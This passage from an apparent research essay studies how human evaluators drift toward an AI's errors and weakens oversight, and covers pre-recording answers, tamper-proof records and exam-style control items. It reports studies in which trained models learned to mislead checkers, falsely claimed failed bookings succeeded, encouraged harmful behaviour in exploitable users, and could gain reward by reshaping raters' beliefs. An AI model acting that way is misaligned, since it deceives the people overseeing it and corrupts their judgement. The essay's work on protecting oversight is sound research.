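share of the AI's errors she can catch = *k*(1 − *D*)

The AI's accuracy appears in the first formula but not in the second. She learns more from a more accurate AI and has fewer chances to absorb its errors, but she still misses the same proportion of the errors she would otherwise have caught.

The loss is negligible if *D* is close to zero, if she has the source open, or if the AI's errors never come up again. It is also small in absolute terms when errors are rare. If an AI gets one fact in 1,000 wrong, drift would add 0.08 missed errors per 1,000 facts, or 80 per million different facts. Whether those 80 matter depends on what they are about.

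An ordinary knowledge test would not reveal the problem. On 100 questions drawn at random from the 1,000 facts, the evaluator's average score would rise from 80 to about 85. Only about five questions would cover facts the AI gets wrong, and she would lose less than half a point on them. Her employer would probably conclude that the work was making her a better evaluator, even though her score on control items based on the AI's known mistakes would fall.

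The example leaves out the ten facts that she didn't know and the AI got wrong. She can't tell these from the other facts she didn't know, so she presumably absorbs the AI's version at the same rate and comes to believe three of the ten errors. This doesn't reduce the number of errors she can catch from memory, but it makes her less likely to look those facts up.

### Errors that match the AI's

Before reading, the evaluator didn't know 200 of the facts, and the AI got 5% of these wrong, as one would expect by chance. Afterwards, she didn't know or was wrong about only 147 facts, but the AI got 9.5% of these wrong.

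*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this kind of overlap before they let doctors and an AI check each other. A hospital would count the cases that both get wrong and compare that with the number expected if their errors were independent. The paper suggests, for instance, rejecting an AI if the count is more than 1.2 times the expected number. In the 1,000-fact example, this ratio starts at 1.0 and rises to 1.9.

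Drift causes only part of that increase. If the evaluator learned the 57 true facts and lost nothing, the ratio would still reach 1.4, because her remaining gaps would be concentrated where the AI couldn't teach her. She would exceed the limit without missing any more errors than before. To tell whether oversight has got worse, an employer should therefore also look at the share of the AI's errors that she catches.

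AI judges offer a parallel to human evaluators working from memory. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on what they knew. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

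Goel and colleagues count two wrong answers as a match only if they are the same wrong answer. Whether errors match also matters when the evaluator is a person. An evaluator who has the wrong date for a treaty will still object when the AI gives a different wrong date, and may find the correct one when she looks it up. If she learned her wrong date from the AI, she will approve it when the AI repeats it. Errors absorbed from an AI therefore harm oversight more than the same number of errors from elsewhere.

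Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They point out that their results are correlations. They didn't make a judge more similar to a model, which is roughly what exposure would do to a human evaluator, and then check whether the judge's marks rose.

The closest measurement in people comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), in which Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Groups of three decided each question by vote. In one condition, an AI broke the question into parts and suggested answers to many of them. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. When people instead chose among three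 candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

The study shows the same pattern as the example, with a larger fall. But people could see the AI's suggestions, so the study measures deference rather than drift. Shi and colleagues also caution that comparing the conditions doesn't show that the assistance caused the difference.

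Their results cast doubt on the example's assumption that the evaluator starts out knowing 80% of both groups of facts. Without help, people were right on about 78% of the questions Gemini got right but only 36% of those it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right on half of all questions but on fewer than a third of those GPT-5-mini got wrong. Questions that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. If the evaluator knew only 20 of the 50 facts that the AI got wrong, 10% drift would make her miss two more errors instead of four, but she would have caught only 20 before the drift instead of 40.

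### Months of exposure

An evaluator who works with the same AI for a year may see its errors many times. Suppose that each month she rereads all 1,000 claims, the AI makes the same 50 errors, and drift affects a tenth of the facts she still has right. She also recovers some of the facts she had lost, either because she forgets the AI's version and remembers the original, or because somebody corrects her.

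If *x* is the share of her 40 original catches that she has lost and *R* is the share of lost ones that she recovers each month, then:

*x* next month = *x* + *D*(1 − *x*) − *Rx*

The losses level off when the two flows are equal, at *x* = *D*/(*D* + *R*). The table shows how many of the AI's 50 errors she could catch, with *D* at 10%.

| Monthly recovery (*R*) | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
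|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| 10% | 36 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| 30% | 36 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

After a month, all three cases look the same. A single test soon after exposure therefore reveals little about the long run, which depends as much on recovery as on drift.

The case without recovery is extreme, but it clearly shows the difference between knowledge and oversight. If the evaluator also kept learning 30% of the remaining true facts each month, after a year she would know about 96% of all the facts and could catch 23% of the AI's errors. Eventually she would know exactly what the AI knew, and would score 95% on a general test but catch none of the AI's errors.

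Some evidence points to recovery. In the experiment with the robbery video, about a third of the chatbot's effect on false memories faded within a week. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed political opinions so little that drift must have been very slow or recovery fast. Constant rates of drift and recovery are also unrealistic. The facts that survive the first few months are probably the ones the evaluator knows best, so her losses should slow. But repetition could speed them up by making the AI's version more familiar each time.

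Forgetting an error doesn't always help, because the evaluator may also forget what she knew before it. Corrections are more dependable, but she gets them only if somebody notices the errors, and the errors that cause drift are mostly ones she let pass.

A new version of the AI may correct the four errors that the evaluator has come to believe. She then no longer misses those errors, but she may reject the four correct answers because they contradict what she learned from the old version.

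### Panels that have read the same output

Employers often have several people judge the same output and take the majority view. If each of three evaluators has an 80% chance of catching an error, and their misses are independent, the majority catches it 90% of the time. With nine evaluators, the figure is 98%.

How far voting protects against drift depends on whether the drift affects the same facts in everyone. Suppose each member again misses 10% of the errors she would have caught. In one case, different members miss errors about different facts. In the other, a tenth of the AI's errors are persuasive enough to mislead everyone who reads them, and the rest mislead nobody.

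| Panel size | Errors caught without drift | Drift on different facts | Drift on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 9 | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 90% |

For a panel of three, the two kinds of drift are almost equally harmful. The difference grows with panel size, because adding members doesn't help catch an error that has misled all of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging suppresses mistakes specific to each judge but not those that all judges share.

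Voting can reduce error detection. If evaluators have a year's exposure without recovery, each catches 23% of the AI's errors, but a majority vote of three catches only 13%, because an evaluator who still remembers the right answer is usually outvoted. A panel should therefore include people who haven't read much of that AI's output, and their objections are worth checking even when they lose the vote.

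Real panels are less independent than their size suggests, even without drift. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

The errors of nine AI judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes. People were therefore more independent than the AI judges, and would have more independence to lose if they all learned from one AI.

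Agreement among people who have read the same AI text can be misleading. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 questions about how an AI had reached its conclusions. On 25 of the questions, at least half chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. The shared text probably led many of them to the same mistake, though they may also have started with the same assumptions.

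Giving each member a different AI might help, but less than one would hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters.

Spiro also looked for signs that the AIs' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after the release of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the AIs would have predicted. They also moved towards the truth, and after controlling for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the AIs. This is only mildly reassuring about skilled forecasters, because the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and nobody knows how many of the forecasters used an AI.

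### What training on ratings could reward

So far, the AI's errors have changed the evaluator's knowledge by accident. When developers train an AI on her ratings, outputs that change what she knows might also earn the AI higher scores.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility mathematically. The usual training methods assume that a person's standards stay fixed. In its framework, the score for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state.

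In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If training adds up the scores as Bob gives them, showing him conspiracy theories earns a positive total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove more generally that if the AI can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, influencing the person becomes the best strategy once training counts scores far enough into the future.

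This reasoning applies less well to plain facts. An AI that knows the right answer can earn approval by giving it, and gains nothing by first persuading the evaluator of a wrong one. The incentive to change evaluators' beliefs would be stronger where good work is difficult and evaluators can come to accept easier work as good. If they gradually came to accept long, confident answers as thorough, an AI could score well without working out the right answer.

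The incentive also depends on how far into the future training counts ratings. Developers commonly collect ratings of single answers, so an answer that persuades the rater while she reads it gets a higher score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and hidden information in AI answers may partly result from this. But an answer that makes the rater more lenient next month gains nothing extra unless training credits it with next month's ratings. Counting only near-term ratings is not a complete safeguard, since some kinds of influence raise ratings immediately and do their harm later.

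Drift could affect training even without such an incentive. In the 1,000-fact example, the evaluator used to mark down 40 false answers and now marks down 36. The AI gets approval for the other four and is more likely to repeat them, which exposes her to the same errors again. If it happens to produce the right answer to one of the four, she may mark that down. This loop doesn't require training to account for future effects, so it seems the more likely way for drift to damage an AI.

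Researchers have observed only parts of this process. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on reward signals based on or designed to resemble human judgements, then had people check the answers under time limits. On questions about long texts, training with one reward signal raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, while the models became hardly more accurate. On programming tasks, the share rose by 18 percentage points. After training, the models' answers included invented evidence and programs that passed simple tests. The study did not test whether reading these answers changed what the evaluators knew.

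In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, they learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it, even when only 2% of users would. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not whether real raters change.

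The claim that training rewards lasting changes in evaluators is therefore derived from other claims. Existing records may not help much in testing it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets of human ratings often include the time of each rating but usually not what the rater had read before. If approval rises over six months, a developer with only those records can't tell whether the AI has improved or the raters have got used to it.

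## Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

An evaluator who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two without relying on a memory that the AI's answer may have changed. Forensic scientists, radiologists and police interviewers have tried versions of this procedure. It is a good way to preserve what someone thought at the time, but it may not protect their memory, and in some experiments answering questions first made people easier to mislead.

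### The procedure step by step

The insurance analyst reads the branch report, closes it, and writes her own answer before she opens the AI's summary. She might write that she is 95% sure claims rose by 11% and 60% sure that burst pipes caused most of the rise. She also gives her reasons, for instance that the figure was in the first table. The software records her answer and the time, prevents anyone from editing them, and only then shows her the summary beside her answer.

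She now sees her 11% next to the summary's 14% and checks the report. If the report gives 11%, she marks the summary wrong. If it gives 14%, she adds that figure on a separate line and notes where she found it. The note shows whether she corrected her answer using evidence, such as the first table in the report, or deferred to the AI because it seemed sure. Her employer can use her confidence ratings to identify which disagreements are most likely to be real errors.

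She could also write her answer with the report open, which would make the record more accurate but give her no practice at remembering. A sensible compromise might be to write from memory, then check the answer against the report and correct any mistakes before locking the record.

When the quarterly summary repeats the 14% on Friday, the record still contains the 11%. The record is useful to her only if she looks at it, so the software should display it automatically.

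### Where people have tried it

Forensic scientists have worked out this procedure in the most detail. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) builds on a method in which examiners document crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. A fingerprint examiner, for example, marks the features of a smudged print before she sees the suspect's clean one, because she might otherwise find the clean print's features in the smudge. She may revise her analysis later but has to document the change. Similarly, a clear AI summary of a long, untidy report could shape what an evaluator finds in the report.

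In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer on 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task but found the AI's advice less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

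An evaluator can agree with an AI less often without judging it better. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and answering first makes an evaluator reject an extra 5% of its claims, right and wrong alike. She catches five more errors and wrongly rejects 45 more correct claims. If she checks the source after every rejection, she makes 45 unnecessary look-ups, which may be worthwhile. If her rejections are final, the extra ones do more harm than good. The radiologists' reluctance to ask a colleague is therefore worrying, because it suggests that people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. An employer could address this by requiring evaluators to check the source whenever their answer differs from the AI's.

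In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), 199 people chose which ingredients to replace in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. Taken together, these arrangements led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than they did when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. The arrangements that worked best were also the least liked, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Evaluators who find the extra step tiresome may start typing any answer that lets them continue.

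More recent studies with language models suggest that recording an answer first is not enough to make people weigh the AI's answer well. In the *EduPanel* study, experts who had rated teaching videos themselves revised their ratings almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, everyone who saw an AI answer had already given a probability, and they still grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers as they researched them. Because nobody saw the AI's answer without giving a probability first, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without that step.

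Recording an answer first also can't protect an evaluator from the influence of AI output she read on earlier days. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants judging faces always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, yet those first answers became more biased as the session went on. Although a first answer is independent of the AI's answer to the same question, the AI's earlier answers may have influenced it.

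### What writing an account does for memory

Recalling something usually helps people remember it later, which psychologists call the testing effect. This is the main reason to hope that writing down an answer would protect the analyst's memory of the 11%, as well as leaving a record of it.

The self-administered interview is a police form that applies the idea to eyewitnesses. Officers can hand it out at the scene when they don't have time to interview everyone. Witnesses are instructed to picture where they were and what they were thinking, report everything they can without guessing, describe the people involved, sketch the scene, and answer further questions about details such as vehicles and lighting.

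In two studies reported in *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) showed people a simulated crime and had half of them fill in the interview form immediately. After a delay, everyone encountered false details, in a news report in one study and in leading questions in the other. People who had filled in the form forgot less and were less influenced by the false details.

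Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, did not find this protection. Their 141 students watched a video of a burglary and then filled in the form, wrote a free account, or wrote nothing. One to two weeks later, they read a news article with eight false details and took a multiple-choice test. The three groups chose the false details about equally often, at 29.7% with the form, 28.4% with a free account and 28.5% with neither.

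Both groups who had written an account chose fewer of the other wrong answers, but writing one did not measurably protect them against the particular errors they had just read. Bird and colleagues had planned the study to detect large effects, so they could have missed a small protective effect. Their multiple-choice test also may not have covered the details people had written down.

The wider evidence gives more support to the form as a way of preserving memories in general. *A meta‐analytic review of the Self‐Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 15 to 19 comparisons, depending on the measure. Witnesses who had filled in the form gave fuller and more accurate accounts later. Their first accounts contained more correct and more incorrect details than those from other formats, and were slightly less accurate overall.

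The questions on a form also affect what people record. In the second experiment by Bird and colleagues, students gave about 43 correct details on the form and 32 in a free account. Nearly all the difference was in descriptions of people, which the form asks for. If the analyst's form asks only for the overall change in claims, her record won't help when the AI gets a cause or a date wrong.

Writing things down could weaken memory if people stop trying to remember what they have saved. Lu, Kelly and Risko, in *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, note that people who rely on an external store often recall less when it is unavailable. Bird and colleagues considered this explanation for some of their results, but their students knew questions would follow, which should have discouraged them from relying on what they had written. An evaluator who knows her record will always be on the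 screen doesn't have that reason to remember it.

### When answering first makes people easier to mislead

In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich reported that younger and older adults who answered questions about an event right after seeing it were more influenced by false details they encountered later. The researchers had expected the early test to protect eyewitnesses from such details. The effect, now known as retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, is the main objection to having evaluators answer first.

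There are two main explanations. One is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so new information can alter it. The other is that people learn from the questions what matters, and then pay more attention when the next text covers it. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments by Gordon and Thomas as support for the second. People who had taken a test spent longer reading the sentences with misleading details, and reported more of those details afterwards. When they had to do another task while reading, the test no longer made them easier to mislead.

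The analyst could be at risk in the same way. She has just written down how much claims rose, so she will probably look closely at that figure in the summary. This helps her if she notices that it differs from hers, but otherwise she may learn the summary's 14% more thoroughly than if she had written nothing.

The 2017 study tested how long the harm lasts. People watched a 42-minute episode of the thriller *24*. Some then answered 33 questions about it without feedback, while others played Tetris. Everyone then read a synopsis at their own pace, in which a third of the critical details were false. When the final test followed immediately, people who had answered questions first gave the false detail 34% of the time, compared with 23% for the Tetris players. A third group, whose synopsis had the critical details underlined and in red, gave it 33% of the time. This fits the idea that the early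 questions do harm by drawing attention to those details.

Another 132 people took the final test 48 hours later. For them, the early questions did not significantly increase the number of false details they gave. Those who had answered the questions got 60% of all the details right, compared with 46% for the Tetris group. The harm had apparently faded within two days, but people still had the usual benefit of having recalled the episode earlier.

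Other results have been less encouraging. Thomas and colleagues discuss a 2011 experiment by Chan and Langley in which early questions still made people easier to mislead after a week. They suggest the results may conflict because Chan and Langley played a recording of the false details, while participants in the Thomas study read them at their own speed.

*Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, 2025) also used a recording and also found lasting harm. People watched 22 minutes of a jewel robbery from the film *Rififi*. A day later, some answered 24 questions about it, and everyone then heard a narrative with eight false details. Before the final test, half of the people read a warning that the researchers could not vouch for the narrative. The warning and final test came soon after the narrative in the first experiment and a day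 later in the second, which used different people. The table covers only the details that the narrative got wrong.

| Before the narrative | Warning | Right, same day | Gave the false detail, same day | Right, next day | Gave the false detail, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | No | 38% | 26% | 42% | 21% |
| No questions | Yes | 42% | 22% | 49% | 20% |
| Questions | No | 23% | 58% | 32% | 51% |
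| Questions | Yes | 36% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

Among people who got no warning, those who had answered questions first gave the false detail more than twice as often as those who had not, on both days. On the same day, they got only 23% of these details right but were more confident in their answers, averaging 74 out of 100 compared with 51 for the others.

Among people who had answered questions, a warning on the same day raised accuracy from 23% to 36%. Wulff and colleagues found no significant benefit from a warning a day later and conclude that warnings work best soon after the misinformation, but the contrast between the two days is weaker than this suggests. The difference between the two gains in accuracy, 13 points and 5, could be due to chance. Among people who had answered questions, false details also fell from 58% to 38% with the same-day warning, not much more than the fall from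 51% to 37% with the late one.

But a 2022 experiment also supports early warnings. A warning given shortly after the misinformation still helped when the final test came 48 hours later. Wulff and colleagues, who cite that experiment, also cite one that left the false detail out of the final test, as McCloskey and Zaragoza had done, and found no extra harm from answering questions first. This result and the success of early warnings are further evidence that the original memory often survives.

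Early questions also help people learn what a later text gets right. In the first *Rififi* experiment, unwarned people remembered 79% of the details that the narrative had repeated correctly if they had answered questions, and 47% if they hadn't. They gained 32 percentage points on these details and lost 15 on the false ones. If *a* is the share of details that a text gets right, their memory improves overall when:

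32*a* > 15(1 − *a*)

This is true whenever *a* is above about 32%, which it should be for nearly every AI summary. But as in the example with 1,000 facts, an evaluator could remember more overall and still be worse at checking the AI.

The fifty-year meta-analysis found no significant effect of testing people before exposing them to misinformation. This counts against the idea that early testing usually does harm, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Gabbert and colleagues found a protective effect, Bird and colleagues found no effect, and Wulff and colleagues found substantial harm.

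### Protecting a memory or only preserving a record

The form of the first answer may explain some of these differences. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) observe that early recall had increased suggestibility only when the first test asked specific questions that came up again in the final one. Witnesses who fill in the self-administered interview mostly describe what they remember in their own words. It may therefore be safer for evaluators to write an open account than to answer questions about particular figures, although the account may leave out the figure that the AI gets wrong.

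Timing probably matters too. People in the 2017 study answered questions straight after the episode, while those in the 2025 study waited a day and by then could answer only about half correctly. An analyst who writes her account as soon as she has read the report, then reads the summary at her own pace, is more like the people in the 2017 study. If so, her memory is most vulnerable for the next hour or so, but by Friday it is better than if she hadn't written the account. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure which difference matters.

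The biggest difference from evaluation, however, is that none of these people saw their first answers again, so they had to rely on memory to notice when the narrative contradicted one. Some probably did notice, since Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent longer reading details that contradicted their earlier answers. In the procedure described here, the software shows the evaluator's first answer beside the AI's, which should help evaluators notice many contradictions they would otherwise miss. Since people who notice a false detail tend to remember the original better, the comparison could remove much of the harm. This is a prediction, because the experiments on early questions did not include such a comparison.

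The analyst therefore best protects her memory by writing a correct answer soon after reading the report, comparing it with the AI's answer immediately, and going back to the report when they differ. If she never looks at her answer again, she has a record of what she believed on Tuesday but may be no better at catching the same error on Friday. Her employer can still use the record to tell whether she once knew the right figure and later lost it, or never knew it.

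The comparison does not protect anything she did not write down. If the form asks what caused the rise and she leaves the space blank, the question may only make her pay more attention to the AI's explanation. It would be worth marking such blanks on the screen so that she knows to check the AI's explanation against another source.

### Why nobody should be able to edit the record

People are bad at noticing changes to their own earlier answers. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping, then had them mark on a scale how much they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. While the participants were busy, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of each person's answers. The participants then explained why they had given some of their answers, including the altered ones.

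Only three people said during the discussion that an answer was not theirs, and another five voiced suspicions afterwards. People corrected 61% of the altered answers, but they usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They accepted the other 39%, and nearly three quarters of the participants accepted at least one.

People answered questions about the film again in a final questionnaire. Where they had accepted an alteration, 68% of their answers moved in its direction, while only 19% of their answers to unaltered statements changed at all. Weak memories may explain part of this gap, because people were probably more willing to accept an alteration when they weren't sure of the answer, and unsure answers change more anyway. Some people may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said, because the final questionnaire came just after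 the discussion.

Even when people corrected the record, only 17% of their corrections matched the original mark exactly, and 64% were closer to the false mark than the original had been. An evaluator who suspects that someone has changed her answer needs the original, because she can't reliably restore it from memory.

How often people accept altered answers varies widely. Stille and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted 41% of switched photographs of strangers they had briefly met, 10% of altered answers about their own past misbehaviour, and at most 6% of switched choices from a police line-up. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews similar research on witnesses, suspects and false confessions. In the kidnapping experiment, the alterations people corrected were larger on average than those they accepted. A change from 11% to 14% is presumably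 harder to notice than one from 11% to 40%.

Saved files have the same weakness. Risko, Kelly and colleagues, in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, had 72 students type lists of spoken words into a computer file. After each list, the students counted backwards for half a minute without seeing the file, then got it back and copied the words onto paper. While they were counting after the fourth list, a researcher added a word to the file, and every student copied it.

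The position of the added word made a large difference. On average, students were 79% confident that they had heard it when it was in the middle of the list, and 46% when it was at the top. Seventeen of the 36 students who found it at the top gave it no chance of being genuine, compared with two of the 36 who found it in the middle. Risko and colleagues also found that people often came to remember the added word as one they had heard.

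An evaluator's record can be altered without anyone deliberately tampering with it. A form might overwrite her first answer when she enters a revision, or an AI assistant tidying her notes might change a figure to match its own summary. She could then read the AI's figure of 14% in her own notes and take it as independent confirmation. She may find a false figure harder to doubt under her own name than in the AI's summary.

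Pereira, Kelly and Risko found in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Store Reduces Susceptibility* that telling people a file may be unreliable helps somewhat. But an evaluator who distrusts her own record has little use for it. It is better to make the record trustworthy by storing the first answer where neither she nor the AI can change it, and adding every revision as a new entry with the time and reason.

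### When there is no answer to record

The method assumes that the evaluator has an answer of her own. Most of the people who questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban did not, so their first answers would have been mostly guesses. When the AI's answer differs from a guess, the evaluator has very little reason to suspect an error, and she may waste time defending a view she had no grounds for.

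She should be free to write "I don't know". If she later feels certain about a point of contract law, the entry shows that she learned it after that date, quite possibly from the AI. Such a record would help with the source confusion that Zindulka and colleagues found, but it would not help her judge the answer in front of her. For that she needs another method, such as looking up the sources or reading arguments for both answers.

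Some tasks have so many good answers that an evaluator's own answer isn't a useful comparison. If she writes her own computer program, for example, the AI's might be different but just as good. She can instead write down what the program should produce for a few inputs, then run the AI's program to check. Before reading an AI's essay or travel plan, she can list what a good one must include.

Such lists of criteria are harder to fix in advance than facts. The graders in the EvalGen study changed their criteria as they read real outputs, and holding them to their first lists would have discarded what they had learned. Keeping a dated copy of each version lets graders improve their criteria and regrade earlier outputs by the new ones.

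The procedure is also useless to an evaluator who has read only the AI's summary. Fogliato's radiologists lost no time by answering first because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. But an analyst checking forty summaries would have to read forty reports to record her own answers.

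## Monitoring and protecting evaluators over months of work

Exam boards have long dealt with a similar problem. They hire many people to judge answers for weeks at a time, and a student's grade shouldn't depend on whether someone marked the paper on the first day or the last. Researchers who study exams call any change in a marker's scoring over time "rater drift". The term covers tiredness and growing strictness as well as changed knowledge, but an employer could adapt these researchers' methods to look for changes caused by an AI.

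### How exam boards check their markers

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes the system that four British exam boards use. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a definitive mark for each. The software inserts these answers, known as seeds, into each marker's work, typically as about 5% of the total. The marker doesn't know which answers are seeds. If her mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking.

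When every 20th script is a seed, a team leader can also respond to a failed seed by reviewing the marker's last 20 scripts and asking her to mark them again (Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, 2009, *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*). At WJEC, a Welsh exam board, a marker who has been stopped must discuss the problem with a senior examiner and mark further items before she can resume.

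The exam boards sometimes have two people mark the same answer independently, especially for long answers. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a study in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 exam scripts. The average correlation between single teachers' marks was 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when the researchers averaged the marks of pairs. In another experiment, adding a second marker produced most of the gain in reliability, and a third or fourth added less.

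Two people who make the same mistake will agree with each other. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems*, a study of people who score videos of teaching, points out that double scoring measures consistency, not accuracy. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that essay markers drifted towards the average of their group. If people who evaluate AI output also came to disagree less, their employer might conclude that quality was improving, when the evaluators could all be learning the same errors from the same model.

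### How much exam markers change

Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, found that markers' collective accuracy in a large American testing programme did not change appreciably over days and weeks, although individuals varied considerably from day to day. The data were 644,670 scores that 1,329 people gave to seeds (answers that experts had already scored) in English tests in 2017. The answers were short and scored from 0 to 2, and markers differed from the experts' score by 0.15 points on average. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that drift over three yearly rounds of testing moved students' results by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

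Other studies have found more drift, which was hard to eliminate. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews a study of 16 markers whose strictness changed significantly over seven days, and several others in which training and feedback reduced such changes without eliminating them. Sykes and colleagues had 33 experienced examiners mark the same 100 answers to an English question. Examiners who received feedback three times did not become more accurate than those who received it once.

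Boards can also adjust the marks, for example by adding two marks to every script from someone who is consistently two marks too harsh. According to a study that Park cites, adjustments based on estimates of strictness worked for one or two months, but after five or six months they were ineffective or made the scores worse. Checks on evaluators would presumably go out of date too, so passing a test in January would be weak evidence of how well someone evaluates in July.

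The reassuring results from American tests may not carry over to AI evaluation. Thousands of students make many different mistakes, so a marker seldom sees one often enough to start believing it, and she has a marking guide that lists what to look for. Someone evaluating AI output may see the same mistake from the same model every week. Adjusting her scores by a fixed number of points wouldn't correct for drift in her factual knowledge, because that drift affects only how she scores the claims the AI gets wrong.

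### Control items that repeat the AI's own errors

To monitor the insurance analyst, an employer would first need to find out what she knows before she reads any of the AI's output. The employer could ask her open questions about facts that matter in her work, including some the AI is known to get wrong, and leave out a random few in case answering affects her memory.

Her employer could then mix control items into her work, as exam boards do with seeds. Suppose she checks 2,000 claims a month and 5% of them, or 100, are controls. If the employer draws the controls at random from the output of an AI that is right 95% of the time, only about five will contain an error. The fall from 80% to 72% in the 1,000-fact example would then go unnoticed, because she would catch an average of 3.6 errors instead of 4.

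Planting more errors helps detect drift only if they are the right errors. The control has to repeat the AI's 14% figure, because the analyst would reject a wildly different one whatever she remembered. Very easy controls are a waste of effort for a similar reason. Rhead and colleagues note that a seed on which every marker agrees may just be a blank answer.

The employer should also include equally plausible errors that the AI has never made, since tiredness or lack of practice would make the analyst worse at catching both kinds. If she gets worse only at catching the AI's own errors, drift is a likely cause, but repetition could also have made those errors feel truer, and ruling that out would take a direct question. The controls should also include correct claims, since otherwise she could do well by rejecting everything.

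Even from well-chosen controls, an employer can learn little about one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 72% in the share of errors that person catches, the employer would need about 440 erroneous controls before the change and as many after it. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* found the same difficulty with scores for teaching, where a few test videos could not measure a rater's error precisely. Pooling results across a team makes more sense, with individual scores used only to spot people doing very badly.

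Each of these controls exposes the evaluator to the AI's error again and could cause some of the drift it is supposed to measure, which is mostly not a problem with exam seeds. An employer can limit the harm by using each error only once per person and sending the right answer afterwards. Sending it immediately would reveal which items were controls, so a weekly list of answers may be a reasonable compromise.

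### Comparison with people who haven't read the AI's output

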